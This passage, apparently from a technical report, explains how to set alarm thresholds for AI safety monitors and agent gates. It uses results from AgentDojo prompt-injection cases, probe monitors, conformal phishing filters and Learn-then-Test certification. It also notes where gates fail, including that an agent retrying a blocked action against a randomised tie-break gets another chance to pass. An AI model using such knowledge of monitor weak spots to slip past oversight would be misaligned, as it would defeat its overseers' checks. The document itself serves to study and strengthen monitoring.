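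The method relies on differential privacy, a limit on how much any single item can affect the answers. If the answers barely depend on individual items, an analyst can't use them to tailor a prompt to those items. With n holdout items, noise of scale σ and a budget of B, changing one item can alter the probability of any set of answers by a factor of at most e^(2B/(σn)).

Suppose σ is 5 percentage points. With 16 items and a budget of one, the factor is about 12, which is almost no protection. With 256 items and the same budget, it is 1.17. With 10,000 items, it is only 1.04 even with a budget of ten. A small selection set would need so much noise that its scores would be little use for comparing prompts.

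### Why large image test sets held up

Reuse has done much less damage to large benchmarks. Researchers spent nearly a decade comparing image classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set than on the original, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set.

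Overfitting to the old images probably does not explain these drops, because models that did better on the old test sets also did better on the new ones, usually by a larger margin. If years of reuse had produced false progress, much of the later models' advantage should have disappeared. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, a change in the data that a larger test set would not have prevented.

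The old test sets held up partly because they were large. The ImageNet set that researchers use for these comparisons has 50,000 images, so an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 0.2 points. With so little noise in each measurement, even many rounds of selection can't inflate a score much. On 16 items, the standard error would be about 11 points.

Similarity between models also reduces overfitting to a reused test set. Horia Mania and colleagues found in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) that ImageNet models agree far more than their accuracy would imply. Chance can reorder two models only through the images on which they differ, as with thresholds on a single gate.

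Prompts for the same model also share many mistakes, but this similarity can't make up for a very small set. Suppose two prompts are equally good, but on 10% of items one is right and the other is wrong. The difference between their measured scores then has a standard error of 0.14 percentage points on 50,000 items, 4 points on 60 and 8 points on 16.

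## Alarm thresholds on AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench

Agent benchmarks have far fewer independent tasks than ImageNet has images, so a team may prefer to set the threshold to meet a fixed false-alarm limit instead of searching for the best score. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tried this on AgentDojo and on ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark for web-browsing agents. ST-WebAgentBench had too few safe tasks to set a threshold. On AgentDojo, the alarm went off on new safe tasks almost twice as often as the limit allowed.

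The October 2026 study has a single author, and both agent tests use one 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B. It can show how an alarm threshold fails, but not how often such thresholds fail in general.

### What the monitors read

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict something, such as whether the agent is about to obey an attacker. Probes require little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. Gao found that capturing them added no detectable delay to a single request.

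Gao compared a monitor that reads activations with one that reads the text available at the same moment and one that combines both. In the agent tests, the text monitor used word patterns, details of the tools and task, and three predictions from a larger, 14-billion-parameter model. The activations are computed from the text the agent has seen, so a probe can make information easier to extract but can't add any that the text lacks.

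The study covers four settings. The last column shows how many independent cases without the predicted event were available for setting the threshold. In the agent tests, these are the safe cases.

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | When it reads | Cases without the event |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Models Under Pressure (MUP) | Whether a message concerns a high-stakes situation | On receiving the message | 69 |
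| LASR | Whether a small Llama model will refuse a request | Before the reply begins | 372 |
| AgentDojo | Whether the agent will carry out the attacker's goal | After the agent receives the hidden instruction, before it acts | 100 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether the task will fail | Before each browser action | 23 |

Gao fixed the monitors and the threshold rule for the two agent benchmarks before generating the test runs. The other two analyses are retrospective because results on those datasets were already known.

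### AUROC and what it leaves out

Researchers usually summarise a monitor's performance by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe episode scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation.

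An operator runs a gate at one threshold, usually one with few false alarms, and AUROC is a poor guide to how many unsafe episodes the gate catches there. The gate with normally distributed scores from the worked example has an AUROC of 0.93 and catches about 68% of unsafe episodes at a threshold that stops 5% of safe ones. A second gate could score 7 out of 100 safe episodes above every unsafe episode and the other 93 below every unsafe episode. Its AUROC would also be 0.93, but a threshold that stops only 5 of the safe episodes would catch no unsafe ones.

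In the first two settings, the combined monitor ranked cases well but missed many of the cases it was meant to catch at strict thresholds. On high-stakes messages its AUROC was 0.957, but it caught only 64% of them at the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm limit and 74% at the one set for 10%. On refusals its AUROC was 0.935, and it caught 72% and 78% at the same two limits. Gao had decided in advance to require 80% at both limits, which was a project rule rather than a general standard. Adding activations to the text monitor still raised detection at the 5% limit, by 26 percentage points for high-stakes messages (95% interval 15 to 43) and by 11 for refusals (8 to 14).

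The monitor with the higher AUROC can also be the worse alarm. In an exploratory test, Gao retrained the refusal probe specifically for false-alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78% and raised fewer false alarms. This is weak evidence for the retraining method, because Gao had already seen the test results and a version aimed at the 5% limit cut detection from 72% to 57%.

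### A threshold set from safe cases alone

Gao set every threshold with the same rule from earlier work on Neyman–Pearson classification, a family of methods that limit one kind of error and then try to reduce the other. A finished gate first scores m independent safe cases. The threshold is the r-th highest of these scores, where r still has to be chosen, and the gate raises an alarm only when a new case scores strictly above the threshold.

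Let q be the true share of safe cases that score above the threshold. The value of q depends on which m cases the team drew. The team wants q to be at most α, the false-alarm limit, with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence.

Now let t be the score that exactly a share α of all safe cases exceed. The threshold is too low only if it falls below t, and this happens when fewer than r of the m cases score above t. If the scores have no ties, the number above t follows a binomial distribution, so:

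P(q > α) = P(fewer than r successes in m trials, each with probability α)

The team picks the largest r that keeps this probability at or below δ. With 100 safe cases and a 10% limit, the probability is 2.4% for the fifth-highest score and 5.8% for the sixth-highest, so the team sets the threshold at the fifth-highest.

Statisticians often write the same result with a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for an unknown share between 0 and 1. Over repeated samples, q follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution. Its mean is r/(m + 1), and its 95th percentile is the bound the team can certify. For the fifth-highest of 100 scores, the mean is 5.0% and the bound is 8.9%.

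The strictest available threshold is the highest safe score, r = 1. It fails only when none of the m cases scores above t, which has probability (1 − α)^m. Requiring this to be at most δ gives the smallest usable sample:

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

| False-alarm limit | Safe cases needed, 95% confidence |
|---:|---:|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

These numbers don't depend on the gate or its scores, so a team can check whether its split is large enough before running anything.

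Unlike Wilson's interval from the opening section, the bound accounts for the team having set the threshold on these same cases. The rule uses no unsafe episodes, which are scarce, so all of them remain available for measuring detection. In machine-learning work on gene selection, *A flexible model-free prediction-based framework for feature ranking* similarly sets each threshold on held-out data from one class and evaluates the classifier only on the other.

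Meeting the minimum is not enough to make a gate useful. With few safe cases, the rule must set a very high threshold to reach the required confidence, so the gate misses unsafe episodes. The next table applies the rule to the worked example's gate with a 10% limit. The last two columns give medians over many calibration splits.

| Safe cases | Threshold | Certified bound | True false-alarm rate | Detection rate |
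|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | Highest score | 7.2% | 1.7% | 50% |
| 100 | 5th highest | 8.9% | 4.7% | 67% |
| 372 | 28th highest | 9.9% | 7.4% | 75% |
| Unlimited | 10% of scores above it | 10% | 10% | 80% |

The team with 40 safe episodes can certify a 10% false-alarm limit, but typically loses 30 points of detection by doing so. Gao's results on refusals show a smaller loss. With 372 cases, the certified threshold caught 78% of refusals at a false-alarm rate of 8.7%. An uncertified threshold set directly for a 10% rate caught 81%, but its false-alarm rate on the test data was 11.4%.

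Coarse scores make the rule even more cautious about raising alarms. If 10 of 100 safe cases share the top possible score, the fifth-highest score is that top score, and no new case can exceed it. A gate with only a few distinct scores, such as the one Kang and colleagues built for reversible actions, could be certified but never raise an alarm.

### ST-WebAgentBench: too few safe cases

The browser agent in ST-WebAgentBench works in SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records. Gao grouped its runs by intent template, so that variants of the same task count once. The monitor that reads activations had an AUROC of 0.874.

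Setting a threshold with 95% confidence requires 59 templates with safe runs for a 5% limit on the false-alarm rate, or 29 for a 10% limit. Only 23 were available. Even a threshold at the highest of the 23 safe scores gives a bound of 12.2%. The team could claim a 10% limit with only 91% confidence, and a 5% limit with 69%. Gao's procedure therefore found no usable threshold, and the software sets it to infinity, so the monitor never raises an alarm.

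A monitor that never raises an alarm has a false-alarm rate and a detection rate of zero, so a results table that listed only false alarms would make it look perfect. Gao therefore reports that the monitor abstained and leaves both rates blank. If a deployed gate abstains, the agent runs without that protection unless the team adds another. In that case, Gao recommends restricting the agent's permissions and escalating decisions.

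The shortage is easy to miss because the raw data look plentiful. The test split alone produced 2,237 scores, one for each browser action in 173 valid runs, but only 28 of its templates had safe runs. A team that treated every action as an independent case would have wrongly concluded that it had more than enough data to certify a threshold.

### Counting by task and not by attempt

The right unit to count is the one on which a false alarm costs something. Suppose an agent may try a task ten times, and a person has to review the task if any attempt sets off the alarm. If safe attempts each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, independently of one another, the chance of at least one is:

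1 − 0.95^10 = 0.401

| Attempts per task | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
| 20 | 64.2% |

Attempts on the same task are rarely independent, so the false-alarm rate per attempt doesn't determine the rate per task. The rate per task can be anywhere from 5%, if the same text sets off the alarm on every attempt, to 50%, if no two attempts ever set it off together. Measuring the rate per attempt more precisely doesn't narrow this range.

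Gao avoids the problem by giving each task the score of its highest-scoring safe attempt and applying the threshold rule to those maxima. With ten attempts per task, to certify a 5% limit per task from single attempts, a team would have to certify about 0.5% per attempt, which takes 585 independent attempts, and then assume that attempts on the same task are independent. Using the maxima takes 59 tasks, or 590 attempts, but needs no assumption about how attempts on the same task are related.

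### AgentDojo: more alarms than the bound allowed

Gao ran the agent ten times on each AgentDojo security case. In the test split, 75 cases had at least one safe attempt, 38 had at least one unsafe attempt, and 31 had both. A case counts as a false alarm if any of its safe attempts exceeds the threshold, and as caught if any of its unsafe attempts does.

The main monitor reads the activations at the last token, or word fragment, of the agent's request. A secondary version averages them over the whole request. Gao set the thresholds on the calibration split and then measured each monitor once on the test split:

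| Monitor | False alarms, 5% limit | Caught, 5% limit | False alarms, 10% limit | Caught, 10% limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Text | 2 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |
| Activations, last token | 0 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 14 of 75 | 20 of 38 |
| Text and activations | 0 of 75 | 1 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |
| Activations, averaged | 0 of 75 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 4 of 38 |

With 100 safe calibration cases, the threshold for the 10% limit on false alarms was the fifth-highest score, which gave an upper bound of 8.9%. But the main monitor flagged 14 of the 75 safe test cases, or 18.7%.

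Noise could have raised this figure if the calibration cases scored unusually low, making the threshold too low, or if the test cases scored unusually high. Gao calculated the combined effect. If both splits came from the same distribution and the cases were independent, the false-alarm rate would average 5/101, or about 3.7 alarms in 75 cases, and the probability of 14 or more would be 0.17%. Even if the true rate were at the certified bound of 8.9%, that probability would be only about 0.6%. Gao concludes that the calibration and test cases differ in some way that affects the scores.

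The rule's guarantee covers only new cases from the same distribution as the calibration cases. More calibration cases from that distribution would have given a more precise threshold for the wrong distribution. The text monitor also exceeded the limit, so the difference isn't specific to activations, although the monitor with averaged activations raised no false alarms.

AgentDojo's cases may not be independent, though, because they share tasks and goals. Gao put different user tasks in each split, and the whole benchmark has only 97 user tasks, so each split of 119 cases (before exclusions) probably contains only about 20 of them. If related cases behaved so similarly that each split was equivalent to half as many independent cases, the probability would rise from 0.0017 to roughly 0.02, which is still small but much weaker evidence.

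The splits may therefore differ partly because one set of 20 tasks happened to be harder for the monitor than the next, which is another kind of sampling noise. A team could test this by repeating the split with different tasks in each part. If the excess appeared in some repeats and not others, adding user tasks would help, but adding attackers' goals or more attempts on the same tasks would not.

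False-alarm rates also differed between environments. At the 5% limit, both of the text monitor's false alarms were in the Slack environment, where they made up 14% of safe cases, compared with 2.7% overall. The monitors also caught unsafe cases only in Slack at that limit. An agent used mainly for messaging could therefore have a much higher false-alarm rate than the average, while the other environments would have had almost no protection. Each environment had too few cases to certify a separate threshold.

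### An AUROC of 0.92 and no unsafe cases caught

The monitor with averaged activations had the highest AUROC on AgentDojo, at 0.922, but it caught none of the 38 unsafe cases when its threshold was set for a 5% limit. The 95% interval for its true detection rate runs from 0 to about 9%, so the small number of cases doesn't explain the poor result.

Part of the contrast arises because the AUROC of 0.922 compares single attempts, while the count of 38 groups all ten attempts on a case. A safe case therefore has ten chances to produce a high score, which raises the threshold. The other three monitors had per-case AUROCs of only 0.79 to 0.80, which fits better with their catching one or two of the 38.

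The threshold for the 5% limit was the second-highest of 100 safe scores. Two safe cases that happen to closely resemble attacks can therefore put the threshold above nearly every unsafe score. They would barely affect the AUROC, because each takes part in only 1% of the comparisons. A larger calibration split would let the team use a lower-ranked score and make the threshold more stable, but it would improve detection only if unsafe cases scored above most of the high-scoring safe ones. Gao later moved more cases into calibration for the refusal data, but detection still did not reach the required 80%.

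The AgentDojo test also fell two short of Gao's minimum of 40 unsafe cases, so Gao formally labels it as having insufficient support. Two more cases could hardly have changed the result, since catching both would have raised the detection rate only from 0 to 5%.

### How the number of attempts changes the result

An agent that tries each task once needs a different threshold from one that retries ten times. Gao reused the stored scores to see how the results changed with the number of attempts, setting a new threshold each time. These are the results for the 10% limit:

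| Attempts per case | Safe cases | Unsafe cases | Text: false alarms | Text: caught | Combined: false alarms | Combined: caught |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 34 | 14 | 8.8% | 64.3% | 11.8% | 64.3% |
| 3 | 55 | 31 | 12.7% | 74.2% | 10.9% | 71.0% |
| 5 | 66 | 33 | 12.1% | 66.7% | 10.6% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 75 | 38 | 20.0% | 57.9% | 20.0% | 57.9% |

Most of the excess over 10% appears only with ten attempts. The mismatch between the splits may mainly affect the highest scores from repeated attempts, or the smaller samples may hide it. It is unclear from the study how serious the mismatch would be for an agent that tries only once.

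The first row uses only the first of the ten attempts. Gao also repeated the single-attempt analysis with each of the other nine. At the 5% limit, only four of the ten analyses had enough safe calibration cases to set a threshold. At the 10% limit, all ten did, but the text monitor's detection rate ranged from 5% to 94%, even though the agent, the monitor and the pool of tasks were the same.

With 18 unsafe cases, the standard error of a detection rate is at most 12 percentage points, which is too small to produce such a range by itself, so the thresholds must have moved as well. With this few safe cases, each threshold is one of the highest few safe scores, and these vary a lot between samples. A certified threshold limits false alarms in every version if the assumptions hold, but it doesn't make detection stable.

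### Good ranking and late alerts in PrefixGuard

Gao cites an earlier paper, *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which reports the same gap between good ranking and useful alarms in monitors that read the record of an agent's steps. After each step, the *PrefixGuard* monitor estimates the risk that the run will end in failure within three more steps. It raises an alert the first time this risk reaches a threshold. Any alert in a successful run counts as a false alarm.

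Huang and colleagues measured ranking by AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of detection. Random scores give an AUPRC equal to the share of positive examples. In the first version of the paper, from May, they set each threshold to allow false alarms on 10% of successful calibration runs. An alert is early if it comes before the last few steps that count as imminent failure:

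| Benchmark | Random AUPRC | Monitor's AUPRC | Failed runs with an alert | Failed runs with an early alert |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WebArena (web browsing) | 0.363 | 0.900 | 28.7% | 0.7% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 0.070 | 0.557 | 96.5% | 17.8% |

The monitor's AUPRC is much higher on WebArena, but its alerts there were nearly useless for stopping a failure in time. The AUPRC is high partly because WebArena runs average fewer than nine steps, so a large share of all steps fall just before a failure, which raises the random baseline.

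The high failure rate probably matters too. Only 7.9% of WebArena runs succeeded, so the AUPRC mostly compares early and late steps of failed runs. A monitor can do well on these comparisons by detecting that a run is near its end. To work as an alarm, it also has to distinguish failing runs from successful ones, which affects the AUPRC much less.

WebArena's low success rate also leaves few successful runs for setting the threshold. The calibration split was a tenth of the 3,486 training runs and probably contained about 28 successful ones. That is just under the 29 needed to certify a 10% limit on false alarms with 95% confidence. The false-alarm rate on the test runs was 7.9%, within the limit, but it was measured on only about 40 successful runs.

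Huang and colleagues released a revised method in September, with monitors trained to look different numbers of steps ahead. Averaged over these settings, it caught 56% to 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark, with an average of 15% to 39% of the run left. On three of the four benchmarks, two of the older methods they compared it with caught 81% to 100% of failed runs, but their alerts came just before the end. The new thresholds use conformal calibration, which limits the average false-alarm rate over many calibration splits but gives no stated confidence that the rate will stay within that limit for the one split a team has.

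Even an early and accurate alarm may not help if the response to it is poor. Gao cites research in which a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 made agents less successful once it was allowed to intervene. None of the tests on AgentDojo, ST-WebAgentBench or WebArena measured what happened after an alarm, so their detection rates don't measure how much harm the alarms would prevent.

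## Fixing the error rate first: an abstention gate, a phishing filter and certified agent gates

Okutomi (2025), in *False Fixed Points*, compared two thresholds for a gate that decides whether a language model may answer a yes-or-no factual question or must abstain. One was chosen for its score, and the other was set to meet a fixed target.

The model first outputs whether any of several listed problems applies, such as a question too vague to settle. If none does, the gate compares the model's stated confidence with a threshold. Okutomi chose two thresholds on 197 development questions and tested them on 335 others. The first threshold had the lowest loss on the development questions. Loss is the squared gap between the model's stated probability and the truth, and each abstention counts as a loss of 0.25, the same as a fifty-fifty guess. The second threshold was meant to match the coverage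 (the share of questions answered) of a simpler prompt.

| Threshold chosen for | Threshold | Development loss | Test loss | Development coverage | Test coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lowest loss | 0.75 | 0.244 | 0.237 | 11.7% | 13.4% |
| Matched coverage | 0.50 | 0.285 | 0.275 | 54.3% | 49.9% |

The threshold chosen for its low loss shows little sign of overfitting, since its loss was slightly lower on the test questions than on the development questions. The test questions may have been a little easier, because the other threshold's loss fell too, but the gap between the two losses narrowed only from 0.041 to 0.038. One reason is that the gate abstained on 88% of the development questions, at a fixed loss of 0.25 each, so chance could affect the loss only through the 23 or so that it answered.

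Coverage at the other threshold fell by 4.4 percentage points, about one standard error, so noise could easily explain the change. But only 49.7% of the answers it let through were right, and its loss was higher than the 0.25 the gate would have scored by never answering. A fixed target controls only the quantity it is set for, and coverage was a poor choice for this gate.

The gate also missed its coverage target on the development questions, answering 54% of them compared with about 59% for the simpler prompt. Lowering the confidence threshold further would not have helped, because a version of the gate with no threshold gave identical test results. The listed problems probably blocked the questions the gate left unanswered.

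### What a fixed target removes and what it leaves

A team that fixes its target error rate first doesn't pick the threshold with the best measured score. If the team chooses the threshold that 10% of safe episodes score above, the unsafe episodes don't affect the choice, so their detection rate at that threshold isn't inflated.

The realised rate still varies by chance. It typically differs from a 10% target by about 4.7 percentage points with 40 calibration cases and 0.9 points with 1,000.

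In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) measured how well target rates carry over to new data. Their gate stops a language model partway through a maths solution that looks likely to fail. After each token, a probe on the model's activations estimates the chance that the final answer will be right, and the gate stops the model when this estimate falls below a threshold. To stop 10% of solutions, the team sets the threshold so that the estimate falls below it at some point in 10% of held-out solutions.

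Across two models and two sets of maths problems, the share of solutions the method stopped differed from the target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average. Noise alone would produce errors of roughly this size with about 1,000 held-out problems. The threshold depends only on how the probe ranks solutions, so the method works even if the estimated probabilities are too high or too low, as long as their order is right.

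A target for how often the gate acts is also easy to calibrate, because nobody has to label the solutions right or wrong. An agent team could set such a threshold on thousands of unlabelled episodes. But meeting the target doesn't show how many of the stopped episodes are unsafe. To limit false alarms, the team needs episodes it knows to be safe.

### Conformal calibration

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, limited false alarms in an email filter with conformal calibration, a method that compares each new score with the scores of known safe cases. They first fixed the model that scores emails, then scored n legitimate emails that they had set aside. For a new email with score s(x), they calculated:

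p(x) = (1 + number of safe calibration emails scoring at least s(x)) / (n + 1)

The filter flags the email if p(x) is at or below the target rate. With 2,000 calibration emails and a 1% target, it flags an email only if at most 19 of them scored as high or higher. The p-value describes how unusual the score would be for a legitimate email, not the probability that the email is phishing.

The method works because a new legitimate email is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 legitimate scores, if it comes from the same source as the others. Its chance of ranking in the top 1% is therefore at most 1%. The count adds one because the ranking includes the new email itself. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% target needs at least 99 legitimate emails, and a 10% target needs at least nine.

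As with the revised thresholds in *PrefixGuard*, this guarantee holds only on average over many calibration sets. Suppose the team in the worked example has 40 safe episodes and wants at most 10% false alarms. The table compares three ways of setting the threshold, assuming no ties. The last rule, which Gao used on AgentDojo, must meet the limit with 95% confidence.

| Rule | Threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Chance the true rate exceeds 10% | Typical detection rate |
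|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Let 4 of the 40 raise an alarm | 5th-highest safe score | 12.2% | 63% | 82% |
| Conformal calibration | 4th-highest | 9.8% | 42% | 78% |
| 95% confidence | Highest | 2.4% | 1.5% | 50% |

Conformal calibration corrects the average error rate with a small loss of detection, but 42% of teams using it would still exceed their limit. Almost no teams using the third rule would exceed theirs, but they would lose much more detection.

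Bista and colleagues show the same variation by drawing smaller calibration sets from their 2,000 emails. They used a 1% target and scores from BERT, a small language model that they had trained for the task:

| Calibration emails | False-alarm rate, mean ± standard deviation | Detection rate, mean ± standard deviation |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.6% ± 0.6 | 98.8% ± 1.2 |
| 500 | 0.6% ± 0.3 | 99.4% ± 0.2 |
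| 1,000 | 0.6% ± 0.2 | 99.5% ± 0.1 |
| 2,000 | 0.6% ± 0.0 | 99.5% ± 0.0 |

The average false-alarm rate stays below 1% at every size, but a single calibration set of 100 emails can easily give a rate above that. The last row contains zeros only because there is just one way to use all 2,000 emails. Another 2,000 would give a somewhat different threshold, and its true false-alarm rate would typically differ by about 0.2 percentage points. Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 legitimate examples, and full human review until a team has collected them.

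### A 1% target that reached 4%

Bista and colleagues also set ordinary thresholds for a 1% false-alarm rate, using a validation split with 1,705 legitimate emails. They compared these with conformal thresholds on 3,911 legitimate test emails and 4,080 phishing or spam emails:

| Scoring model | Distinct scores | False alarms, ordinary | False alarms, conformal | Detection, ordinary | Detection, conformal |
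|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

The ordinary threshold for Claude produced a false alarm rate of 4%, four times the intended 1%. The gap is far too large to be explained by overfitting to noise in the validation split. A true rate of 1% measured on 1,705 emails has a standard error of 0.24 percentage points, so 4% is about twelve standard errors away.

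Tied scores are a better explanation. Claude gave only 11 different scores, so the filter could not flag exactly 1% of legitimate emails. One threshold flagged 0.8% of the legitimate emails in the test split, and the next one down flagged 4.0%. The conformal results suggest that the calibration data had the same gap. The conformal threshold stayed at the stricter level even with a 5% target, so at least 100 of the 2,000 calibration emails must have scored at or above the lower threshold.

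Suppose a team sets its threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on legitimate validation emails and flags everything at or above it. Many emails share that exact score, so the filter flags them all, for a false-alarm rate of about 4%. The same procedure would give 1.5% for GPT-4o, whose possible rates on the test emails jump from 0.1% to 1.5%. Both figures match the results of the ordinary thresholds. BERT's scores have few ties, and its threshold stayed within the target.

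If this is what happened, a larger validation split would not have helped. Recounting the flagged validation emails after setting the threshold would have revealed the problem, and flagging only emails above the tied score would have fixed it. The conformal formula avoids the mistake because it counts every email whose score ties with the new one's. Bista and colleagues also say that an ordinary threshold could match the conformal one exactly if someone knew where to set it.

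Correct counting can't make coarse scores more useful, though. GPT-4o's conformal threshold missed 44% of phishing and spam, which Bista and colleagues consider too many to deploy. They tried two remedies:

- They added randomness to GPT-4o's answers and averaged three scores per email. This produced 105 distinct scores, and the conformal threshold caught 73.2% with 0.5% false alarms. With a single random answer per email, it caught only 28.5%.
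- They broke ties at random, which raised detection to 80.0% with 1.1% false alarms. But 17.2% of decisions then depended on the random draw.

Random tie-breaking works less well for agents. If the gate draws again on each attempt, an agent that retries a blocked action gets another chance to pass.

### When new safe cases look different

Like Gao's rule, conformal calibration assumes that new safe cases resemble the calibration cases. Bista and colleagues tested this by calibrating on legitimate emails from one public collection and testing on legitimate emails from another. In one direction, BERT's false-alarm rate rose to 2.1%, though the target was still 1%.

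Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, found a larger failure in a detector for text copied from one AI agent to another. For each of the two models that wrote the replies, Xiao set a threshold that falsely flagged fewer than 2% of 192 legitimate replies. On 192 replies to new kinds of request, the detector raised 15 false alarms for one model and 69 for the other.

Each set of replies came from only 24 request templates, with eight replies per template, so the effective samples were smaller than the reply counts suggest. Fifteen alarms could have come from two templates, which chance might explain. Sixty-nine alarms must have come from at least nine of the 24 templates, whereas no calibration reply had scored above the threshold. If the two sets of templates were alike, the probability of a split this uneven would be below 0.1%, so the new templates and record formats must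 have changed the scores.

### Learn-then-Test step by step

The conformal formula limits how many safe cases the gate stops. A team may care more about the unsafe cases it lets through. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, used a method called Learn-then-Test to limit the share of allowed cases that are unsafe. The method works as follows:

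1. Before looking at the calibration split, the team fixes the gate and lists its candidate thresholds in order, starting with the strictest.
2. For the first threshold, it counts the calibration cases that the gate would allow (N) and how many of those are unsafe (K).
3. It calculates the probability of seeing K or fewer unsafe cases if the true share were exactly at the limit α. If this probability is at most δ, which is 10% in their experiments, the threshold passes.
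4. It moves to the next threshold and repeats the test, stopping at the first failure. It then uses the most permissive threshold that passed. If none did, it has no certified threshold.

The probability in the third step comes from the binomial distribution:

p = Σ C(N, k) α^k (1 − α)^(N − k), summed over k from 0 to K

For example, suppose the limit is 10% and the calibration split gives these counts:

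| Threshold | Allowed | Unsafe among them | p | Result |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.20 | 30 | 0 | 0.042 | Pass |
| 0.30 | 50 | 1 | 0.034 | Pass |
| 0.40 | 70 | 3 | 0.071 | Pass |
| 0.50 | 90 | 6 | 0.193 | Fail, so stop |
| 0.60 | 110 | 6 | 0.068 | Not tested |

The team uses a threshold of 0.40. At 0.50, 6.7% of the 90 allowed cases are unsafe. This is below the 10% limit, but 90 cases are too few to rule out a true share above it. A threshold of 0.60 would have passed, but the team never tests it.

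The team can test many thresholds without increasing the risk of error because it stops at the first failure. A threshold is bad if its true unsafe share exceeds the limit. The team can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes, and the chance of that is at most 10%. If the team instead tested every threshold and kept the best that passed, each bad threshold would have its own chance of passing by chance.

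As with Gao's rule, even a threshold with no errors can pass only if it allows enough calibration cases, at least 45 for a 5% limit or 22 for a 10% limit. Messoudi and Mansar removed any threshold that allowed fewer than 25, because very strict thresholds would otherwise fail for lack of data and stop the procedure at once.

### Certifying gates on agent runs

One of their six datasets was ATBench, a benchmark of recorded agent runs labelled safe or unsafe. They used 500 runs to fit models and list thresholds, 250 for calibration and 250 for testing. About half of the runs were unsafe. The gates classified records of finished runs, shortened if they were long, so the results don't show whether the gates could stop an agent in time.

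Messoudi and Mansar compared Learn-then-Test with an ordinary rule, which picks the threshold that blocks the fewest safe runs while keeping the measured unsafe share within the limit. Of the seven scoring models they tried on ATBench, three earned a certificate at one or more of these limits:

| Limit | Scoring model | Unsafe share, ordinary | Safe runs allowed, ordinary | Unsafe share, certified | Safe runs allowed, certified |
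|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | PCA-Ridge | 6.8% | 62.6% | 1.9% | 39.7% |
| 5% | GPT-6-Luna | 10.8% | 50.4% | none | none |
| 5% | Kev-ft | 7.1% | 80.2% | none | none |
| 10% | PCA-Ridge | 10.1% | 67.9% | 7.8% | 63.4% |
| 10% | GPT-6-Luna | 12.0% | 55.7% | none | none |
| 10% | Kev-ft | 14.6% | 89.3% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| 15% | PCA-Ridge | 13.6% | 72.5% | 10.1% | 67.9% |
| 15% | GPT-6-Luna | 16.3% | 62.6% | 12.0% | 55.7% |
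| 15% | Kev-ft | 15.7% | 90.1% | 14.6% | 89.3% |

PCA-Ridge is a simple classifier built on a larger model's representation of the text, and Kev-ft is a small model that Messoudi and Mansar trained partly on ATBench runs. The ordinary thresholds exceeded their limits in eight of the nine rows, usually by a few points, but none of the six certified thresholds exceeded theirs.

Certification barely reduced the share of safe runs allowed in some rows and greatly reduced it in others. For Kev-ft, the share fell by less than one percentage point at the 15% limit but by 76 points at the 10% limit, although Kev-ft separated safe from unsafe runs better than any other model. One badly scored calibration run may explain the larger drop. At a 10% limit, a threshold that allows 25 runs passes if none is unsafe, but with one unsafe run it has to allow at least 38. A single unsafe run with a very low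 score could therefore have stopped the procedure almost immediately. At a 15% limit, 25 allowed runs are enough even if one is unsafe, so the same run would not stop it.

Across all six datasets and six limits, the ordinary rule exceeded the limit on test data in 51.7% of the settings where it returned a threshold, and Learn-then-Test did so in 7.8%. The ordinary rule's rate is expected, because a threshold set right at the limit with no safety margin should exceed it about half the time. Its average excess was only 1.2 percentage points, counting settings within the limit as zero. Learn-then-Test avoided most of these excesses but returned no threshold in 129 of 282 settings. At the 5% limit, it returned a threshold in only 10 of 47 settings.

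### A loose bound in CASEL

Learn-then-Test can use an exact binomial calculation because each case is either safe or unsafe. In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) wanted instead to limit average harm, which counts a failed action more heavily if its consequences are worse. Their method decides which of an agent's tool calls can run directly and which need a check first, such as a trial run or human approval. They tested it only in simulation.

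They measured harm on a scale from 0 to 1 and used Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any measurement on such a scale. For K thresholds listed in advance, a threshold passes if:

measured harm + √(ln(K/δ)/(2n)) ≤ limit

Here n is the number of calibration actions that would run directly. The square root is a safety margin. Dividing δ by K is another way to allow for testing many thresholds, since it covers all of them at once.

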